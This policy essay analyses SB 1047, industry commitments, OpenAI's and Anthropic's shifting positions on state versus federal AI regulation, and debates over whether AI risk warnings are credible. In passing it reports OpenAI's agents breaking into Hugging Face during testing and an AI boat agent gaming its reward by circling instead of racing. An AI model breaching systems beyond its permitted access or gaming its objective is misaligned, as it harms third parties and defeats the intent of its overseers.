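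Wiener also wrote in the letter that he wanted the requirements in law because voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". In May he had warned that growing investment would pressure companies to move fast at the expense of safety.

By August, Senator Scott Wiener and his office were repeating the argument. Wiener told KQED that he was simply requiring testing that the laboratories had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". When the Assembly passed SB 1047, his office said that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", and the office repeated the sentence after the final Senate vote.

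Written out, the appeal to commitments is as follows:

1. The largest developers have promised to test their models and guard against severe harm.
2. SB 1047 requires only what they have promised.
3. A law is reasonable if it requires only what companies have promised.
4. Therefore SB 1047 is reasonable.

Nobody disputed the promises, and Wiener gave a sensible reason for making them binding. But the claim that the bill required nothing more is weak. A coalition of industry associations told the Senate committee that SB 1047 was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments", and the June version of the bill did go further than the promises.

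| Duty in SB 1047, June 2024 version | Closest earlier promise |
|---|---|
| Assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm | White House: test major new models for weapons, cyberattack and self-copying risks |
| Protect the model from theft and misuse | White House: restrict access to unreleased model weights |
| Adopt a written safety and security protocol before training | Seoul: publish a safety framework |
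| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model beyond thresholds that the company sets |
| Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | None |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | White House: "work toward" sharing information with governments, with no deadline |
| Certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury | None |
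| Pass an outside audit, from 2028 | White House: use independent experts in testing, but not to audit compliance |

The bill matched the companies' promises even less closely in April, when the Senate committee's staff made the argument. It already included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the companies did not promise anything comparable until the Seoul summit seven weeks later.

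William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), the two former OpenAI employees, made the point more carefully in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, writing that developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. They thought the main difference was that SB 1047 would make companies show the public that they were keeping these commitments, and hold them accountable if they did not.

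That difference is large. Under the June version, a court could have fined a developer up to 10 per cent of what it had spent developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. A company can sincerely promise to test its models and still object to a prosecutor having the power to decide whether it tested them well enough. The promises do support the narrower conclusion that the bill's central duty to test was feasible and that the largest developers had accepted it in principle.

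### The charge of inconsistency

Reporters noticed the contrast between what the industry had said in 2023 and what it did in 2024. In July, Fortune (2024) noted that some of the companies and AI leaders fighting the bill had earlier called for regulation. KQED opened its August article with the warnings and pledges of 2023, then reported that many who had raised safety concerns were now dismissing them as science fiction, but it named nobody who had done both. One critic it quoted, Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, called the risks "hypothetical". An accusation against a whole industry is hard to test because the bill's opponents may not be the people who gave the warnings.

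Saunders and Kokotajlo had both resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. On 22 August 2024, the day after OpenAI declared its opposition to the bill, they criticized the company and its chief executive, Altman, in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. They quoted Altman's "lights out for all of us" to show that he agreed with scientists who feared extreme risks. They said he had repeatedly called for regulation and had asked Congress for government intervention, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They also quoted an older promise that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", linking to the complaint in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

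Supporters of SB 1047 accurately presented Altman's "lights out" remark as a worst case, but his Senate testimony supports their argument better because he asked for binding rules only in the testimony.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also used the testimony to challenge Altman's assurances about OpenAI. In his written statement to the Senate, he had described the company's approach to releasing models as cautious and gradual, and its internal security controls as strict. They alleged that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of the company's safety procedures, and they cited a major security breach. They also said that OpenAI had threatened to take back millions of dollars in equity from departing employees who would not give up the right to criticise it. They conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous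 system. The incidents do not show that such a system is coming. But if the allegations are right, they give Wiener's worry about voluntary promises some support from inside a company that had made them.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the accusation by strongly disagreeing with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. In its letter about the bill, OpenAI had supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that the federal government should set the rules for it.

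Saunders and Kokotajlo's reasoning depends on these claims:

1. Altman asked lawmakers to regulate powerful AI.
2. SB 1047 is the kind of regulation he asked for.
3. A company that asks for a kind of regulation and then opposes it is not objecting in good faith.
4. Therefore OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 are not in good faith.

Altman's request is on the record, but the claim about good faith needs a qualification. A developer can want regulation and still resist a particular bill, as the two men's own praise of Anthropic shows. Anthropic had withheld its support, asked for specific changes, and later judged the bill probably beneficial on balance. The two men complained that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had offered excuses rather than amendments. Senator Scott Wiener's office had made the same point a day earlier in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that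 OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill.

Showing that OpenAI had been inconsistent would discredit only OpenAI. It would not rebut Ng's objection that the bill should have regulated applications rather than the technology, or show that SB 1047 was a good law. Musk, by contrast, had signed the 2023 call for a pause, and in late August he said that California should "probably" pass the bill, citing his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. His consistency made him a more credible ally, but it was not evidence of what the bill would do.

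Saunders and Kokotajlo did not show that SB 1047 was the kind of regulation Altman had requested. The bill went less far than his proposals in one respect, since it included no licensing agency, but it was a state bill and he had made his proposals to Congress.

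## Did developers' calls for regulation mean only federal rules?

OpenAI answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that it wanted regulation to be federal. If Altman had only asked for federal rules, his company could oppose a California bill without contradicting him. The defence depends on what he asked for in 2023 and whether OpenAI later supported federal rules that would bind it. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but disagreed with OpenAI about what states should do in the meantime.

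### OpenAI's letter of 21 August 2024

In a letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, first raised national security (OpenAI, 2024). The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave oversight to the state's Attorney General and a new Board of Frontier Models. Kwon argued that such risks were "best managed by the federal government", whose scientific, defence and intelligence agencies could handle a crisis and its international consequences. He added that experts were scarce, and that if states competed with federal agencies to hire them, expertise would be spread too thinly and policy would become more fragmented.

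Kwon's other main argument was that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, while a single federal policy would help the United States lead on global standards and keep its advantage over China. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Kwon wanted the federal government to be the main regulator of AI, as it was for the telephone and the internet, and thought states should keep to matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants.

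The national security argument is partly persuasive. A state prosecutor would find it hard to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care against a biological attack, especially if the relevant intelligence was classified. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers and the annual check to private auditors, so California would not have run weapons tests itself. Kwon's point about scarce experts was weaker by August because Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state body that would have needed the most specialists. The patchwork of state laws was still a prediction, since no other state had passed a comparable law.

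### What other opponents wrote

Trade associations had been making the federal argument since March, when a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" and that SB 1047 would add to the confusion. The associations used the same words in a May letter to the Appropriations Committee, which SIIA (2024), a software industry group, posted online.

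By 23 August the coalition had given up on amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill and called for a national approach. As evidence that the coalition's members supported one, it noted that many had signed the White House voluntary commitments. Those commitments carried no penalty, so the coalition was offering promises as an alternative to a law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill and cited two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

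The passages reporters quoted from Google's and Meta's letters have little to do with which government should regulate. Local News Matters (2024) quoted Google predicting that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta predicting that the bill would deter innovation there. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to the burden on developers who release their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Both objections would apply equally to a federal law with the same text. Meta also had less apparent inconsistency to explain than OpenAI, because Meta's leaders had not signed the Statement on AI Risk.

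### Wiener's reply

Wiener replied to OpenAI on the day of its letter. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes him agreeing that "ideally Congress would handle this" but adding that it "has not done so, and we are skeptical Congress will do so". Earlier that month he had pointed out that Congress had not even passed a data privacy law.

He also dismissed the warning that companies would leave. The bill covered any company doing business in California, so a developer would gain nothing by moving its headquarters. This is a good answer to the fear of relocation, but it doesn't address Lofgren's other worry, that companies might withhold models from Californians.

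Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", and he was nearly right. Kwon named the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the new board, but objected only that a state would be in charge of them, and he proposed no amendments. Wiener could not have met that objection by rewriting the bill. But a company that objects only to state regulation ought to accept similar duties in a federal law.

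Saunders and Kokotajlo, former OpenAI employees, argued that California did not need to wait for Congress, because a later federal law could preempt the state's. They were right that SB 1047 would not have limited what Congress could do. But preemption would have depended on what Congress wrote, and until then developers would have had to comply with California's rules without knowing how long they would last.

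### Does the defence fit Altman's testimony?

OpenAI's preference for federal rules fits Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he made his proposals to Congress. But he did not ask states to stay out. The closest he came was briefly echoing Marcus's warning about conflicting state rules.

Altman's written comparisons are also consistent with state regulation. He compared AI licensing to the licensing of banks and power generation, among other things, and American states license banks and approve power plants. The claim that only the federal government should regulate frontier models first appears plainly in OpenAI's 2024 letter.

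The testimony also set a standard for judging OpenAI's later conduct, because Altman had asked for binding licences, tests and audits. If OpenAI objected to SB 1047 only because it was a state bill, one would expect the company to support such requirements in Congress.

### The federal bills OpenAI named

Kwon wrote that members of Congress had "presented a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". His example was the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, which OpenAI had endorsed. The bill would have written the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, into law, and the institute would have worked with companies on voluntary standards. It would not have required developers to test models, report incidents or delay releases.

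He named two other bills that OpenAI supported. The CREATE AI Act would have given researchers access to shared computing power and data, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would have paid for training in AI. Neither would have regulated OpenAI. Congress did not pass the bill for the institute.

OpenAI did support one federal measure with some binding force, President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and share their safety test results. It did not require the models to meet any level of safety, and a later president could cancel it, as Trump did in January 2025.

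Stronger federal proposals existed. In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had both questioned Altman at the May hearing, published a framework for AI legislation that included a licensing system run by an independent body, which was close to Altman's own proposal. Kwon did not mention the framework or licensing in his letter. The framework was only an outline, so OpenAI had no bill text to endorse, but it could have asked for a bill.

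### Preemption without federal duties in 2025

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI responded the next month by asking for federal preemption of state AI laws and proposing a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. It argued that burdensome state rules would help China. Preemption usually replaces state rules with federal ones, but there was almost no federal AI law at the time. Under this proposal, a developer could have avoided state regulation without accepting any binding duty in return. That is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency Altman had proposed two years earlier.

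Republicans in Congress then tried to use President Trump's large tax and spending bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, without federal safety rules to replace them. Altman told senators in May 2025 that he favoured a single, light-touch federal framework, but he did not endorse the ten-year ban.

Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety policies and giving outside researchers access to their models, but that no federal statute required them to. He proposed a national transparency standard that would make these practices mandatory. He accepted that such a standard could supersede state laws, but thought that a moratorium without one would leave the country with neither state nor federal protection. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove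 the moratorium on 1 July 2025.

OpenAI took a different approach in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, when it sent a letter asking the state to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements (OpenAI, 2025). PYMNTS reported that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code is tied to a binding law, but the agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute, were voluntary. Lehane was in effect asking California to accept a voluntary federal agreement in place of its own legal duty.

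Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month, even though it too preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. It said AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus, the same argument Wiener had made to OpenAI a year earlier.

In December 2025, Trump renewed the effort to block state AI laws with an executive order. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered most burdensome. Trump also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws identified as burdensome, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to preempt state rules. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, but did not itself impose safety duties on developers. It also could not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which only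 Congress or the courts could displace.

### The developers' proposals of 2026

The federal debate changed in 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Bullock recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and had mostly engaged with the issue by trying to preempt state safety laws. On 2 June a new executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the administration went further that month by effectively restricting the deployment of Mythos-class models and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The group calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

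OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day of the executive order. The company asked Congress to make frontier developers evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, secure their model weights and undergo an annual audit, with "enforceable consequences" for failure. It also wanted CAISI to eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. Unlike the bills OpenAI had named in 2024, this plan would impose binding duties on the company itself.

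The plan was still weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not "approve or block deployments", whereas Altman's agency could have revoked a licence. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that state law might disappear years before the federal system worked, because Congress could pass preemption quickly but the testing methods and qualified assessors did not exist yet.

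In a competing framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) told Congress not to preempt state law unless it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. Even then, it said, preemption should cover only specific tasks, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and people should keep their right to sue under state law. Anthropic proposed regulating developers that have large revenues or research budgets and train models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's computing threshold.

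Amodei wrote in an accompanying essay that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI", as Quartz (2026) reported. He and Anthropic differed slightly in emphasis on blocking unsafe models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Anthropic's framework called for some way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but it offered several options and let lawmakers start with a lighter one.

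In July, Hassabis made a third proposal, calling for a US-led standards body to which developers would submit new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Axios reported that industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews would be voluntary at first, but might later become a condition of selling a model. This plan for national oversight was clearer than anything in Google's quoted objections to SB 1047.

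### OpenAI's return to the states

OpenAI also gradually changed its position on state laws. In April 2026 it supported a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI's representative, while testifying for the bill, warned of a patchwork of state rules and called for a federal framework. The bill would have become inactive if Congress passed overlapping legislation. Such a clause reasonably addresses the fear that state rules will interfere with federal ones, and Kwon could have asked for one in SB 1047.

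By July, Lehane was praising what he called "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he kept the part of the 2024 argument that said states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. But he treated the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the beginnings of a national standard, whereas Kwon had seen the start of a patchwork.

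Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills. One, AB 1864, would make companies that sell synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards, to protect against AI-assisted biological attacks. In 2024 Kwon had argued that federal agencies should handle biological risks.

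Lehane acknowledged part of the change in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), where he wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, which is close to Wiener's 2024 reply. The growth in capabilities may well explain the change, but by then OpenAI was also subject to state frontier laws that it could not stop. A company in that position has a practical reason to prefer state laws that resemble one another, followed by a single federal law.

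### What Congress considered in 2026

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers above a revenue threshold would have to publish safety frameworks, and that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and the same casualty and damage figures to define catastrophic risk.

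The draft would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft's text contained no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written.

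OpenAI's Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a "rigorous" federal law before overriding state laws. Both companies could therefore accept preemption, but they differed over how much federal regulation Congress should provide in exchange.

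Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork.

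On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits in May 2023, more than three years earlier.

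*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were meanwhile drafting a stricter bill and discussing requiring developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by 14 September and were still arguing over who would run the tests. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for a national framework during these talks.

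An older bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, was also still pending. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced it in September 2025 to make developers put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deployment, reviving part of what Altman had suggested to the same two senators. An opinion piece from the Alliance for Secure AI in Fortune (2026) listed the bill among the measures worth watching in August. Lehane did not name it in his July or September post.

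| Measure in Congress | Duties on developers | Effect on state laws | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, 2023 | None; resources for researchers | No general ban | OpenAI endorsed it |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | None; voluntary standards and testing | No general ban | OpenAI endorsed it |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | None | Would have blocked most state AI regulation | Anthropic opposed it |
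| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Federal testing before deployment | No general ban | OpenAI did not name it in its July and September 2026 posts |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks and audits, with daily fines | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | OpenAI welcomed it; Anthropic set conditions for any preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Uniform national standards | OpenAI backed parts of it |
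| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty to design against catastrophe; government could block a release | Would override state AI laws | OpenAI lobbied for a national framework during the talks |

OpenAI's support in 2026 for binding rules makes its preference for federal regulation more credible than it was in 2024, but does not show what the company would have accepted while the legislature was considering SB 1047. The federal bills OpenAI cited then would not have bound it, and seven months later it asked the federal government to remove state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's letter to Wiener was consistent with Altman's wish for federal action, but the company's conduct over the next year did little to advance the binding system he had described.

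In September 2026, two years after Wiener told OpenAI that Congress had not acted, the company was urging Congress to act before it adjourned. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that Congress had still not enacted a federal framework. A week later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

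## Are executives' warnings good evidence of danger?

OpenAI objected to California regulating frontier models but did not deny that they might become dangerous. Other opponents of SB 1047 criticized the warnings themselves. Some thought the danger too speculative to legislate about, and others suspected that executives talked about catastrophe because it was good for business.

### Hypothetical risks and present harms

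Representative Zoe Lofgren, whom OpenAI later quoted, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but thought SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought it neglected misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people, she wrote, but there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or produce weapons. She added that there were not yet any standardised tests to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm.

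Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the risks were "well-documented and acknowledged by the developers of our most advanced frontier models". He cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Amodei's Senate testimony. He had mostly left it to others to cite the companies' own warnings, and he also offered evidence from outside the companies. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and said that such tools had gone in a year from "absolute crap" to "quite good". Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Wiener also denied that the bill was about "Terminator" scenarios, since a harm can be catastrophic without threatening human survival.

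None of this evidence concerned a model that had helped anyone make a weapon, but a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be passed before one happens. Lofgren's point about testing is harder to answer, because Amodei himself had told senators that the science was in its infancy. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just issued detailed draft guidance, and that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never act.

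He did not persuade her. On 19 August, after the bill was amended, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, told the Speaker of the Assembly that it still lacked an "evidentiary basis" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them. That is a reasonable alternative, but people who propose it have accepted that the danger deserves a response.

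Wiener responded to the concern about neglecting present harms by pointing out that California's legislature usually considers proposals one at a time, while Congress often bundles them. He listed nine other AI bills from the same session, on matters such as deepfakes, election misinformation and automated decisions. Legislators had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration. He added that some companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed those bills. The list is good evidence that the legislature could work on both kinds of harm, although none of the nine bills addressed environmental damage or lost jobs.

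The journal Nature shared Lofgren's complaint. In an editorial quoted in the paper *Big bang, low bar*, it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such criticism rests on the empirical claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

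Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In later versions of the experiment, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

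The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms.

| Study | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 (scale of 1 to 5) |
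| 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (scale of 1 to 10); neither significant after adjustment |
| 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (scale of 1 to 5), impact up 0.11, likelihood up 0.07 (scale of 1 to 10); none significant after adjustment |

Only the 0.42 drop in the May study supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June study. In the June study, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

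These results count against the claim that frightening headlines distract the public. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, where committee time is limited and a bill on one subject might displace a bill on another. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not to years of coverage. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

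Extinction may be a poor subject for rousing the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings are about how well warnings persuade people, so they don't show whether the warnings are correct.

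### Who gains from a warning?

Critics who doubted the executives' motives had two theories. One was that the warnings served as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The other was that the companies were trying to shape regulation to suit themselves, known as regulatory capture, by encouraging rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave a version of the capture theory in 2023. He compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, who included "Baptists" who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining America and "Bootleggers" who expected to get rich selling it illegally (Fortune, 2023). That autumn, Andrew Ng put it more bluntly, telling the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're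 creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (Business Insider, 2023).

Critics of SB 1047 repeated both complaints. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), a16z partner Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and the safety concerns behind it "largely science fiction". Ng wrote in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (TIME, 2024) that some companies with proprietary models had lobbied for rules to "kneecap" free competitors, and he urged Newsom not to give in to "irresponsible fear-mongering".

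The firm's formal letter to Wiener was more careful. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the cost of compliance and did not accuse anyone of inventing a danger. The bill as then drafted required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The firm wrote that large companies had "armies of lawyers" for such work, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, "to the benefit of big tech".

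The firm also disputed Wiener's assurance that a $100 million threshold protected start-ups. Several companies it funded had raised more than that to pay for training. It read the bill as covering anyone who modified a covered model, whatever the cost, and argued that the bill would soon cover many more models because the computing used to train them was growing about fourfold a year. Amendments later that month addressed some of these objections. Ng acknowledged that they removed criminal perjury penalties and exempted developers from some duties if they spent less than $10 million or $100 million, depending on the work. The cost of audits and legal advice remained, as did the worry that large companies would stop releasing models openly.

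Andreessen Horowitz's letter also gives a reason to doubt the capture theory. The firm wrote that "nearly every major developer" had pushed back against SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI did oppose it, which is hard to explain if the bill favored big companies. But Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting, according to Fortune (2024). Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill.

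This opposition is strong evidence that the executives had not issued their warnings to obtain a law like SB 1047, but weaker evidence about other laws. In 2023 Altman had asked Congress for licensing, which can keep new competitors out of a market, although he also wanted to spare start-ups. Lofgren and Eshoo raised the possibility that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might come to influence the regulators. That could happen without anyone planning it, and even though the firms opposed the bill in 2024.

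The test does not weaken the advertising theory. A company that warned of catastrophe to make its product sound powerful would want the publicity without the law, and would have behaved as OpenAI did. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe and disliked state regulation would have behaved the same way, so OpenAI's conduct cannot settle which theory is right.

### Clark, Sacks and Anthropic

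Anthropic is a better test of the capture theory because it supported regulation. On 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and sees that the shapes are clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that when people look closely at AI, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

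Clark said he was "deeply afraid" and gave three reasons. Anthropic's latest model, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier ones. Developers were using AI to write parts of the software for training its successors. AI systems also still pursued the wrong goals, as in an experiment he and Amodei had described at OpenAI in 2016. A program steering a boat in a video game had learned to collect points by driving in circles, setting the boat on fire, instead of finishing the race. Clark asked the public to demand information, without arguing for a particular bill: "Are you anxious about misaligned AI systems? Force us to publish details on this."

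David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X the next day. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took the core claim to be that talk of AI safety was "a mere commercial tactic". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

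A week later, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

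Sacks's charge is weak as he worded it, because SB 53 exempts start-ups from its main duties. A narrower charge would be that the law favors Anthropic over some large competitors. Anthropic was already publishing its safety policies, so a law requiring publication would require little change from it and might require more from them. The advantage is probably small, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing theirs too.

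The dispute resumed in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei for turning the public against AI, which Baker feared was hurting AI companies' business. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to design proposals that would slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks predicted that a federal regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn thought Sacks offered a false choice between regulation and competition, and observed that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

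Baker's complaint fits badly with the theory that warnings are advertising, because warnings that turn people against AI and encourage opposition to data centres would harm Anthropic. Amodei, however, denied that executives' warnings were the main cause of public hostility, which he blamed on "a crisis of trust". If he was right, his warnings harmed his company less than Baker supposed.

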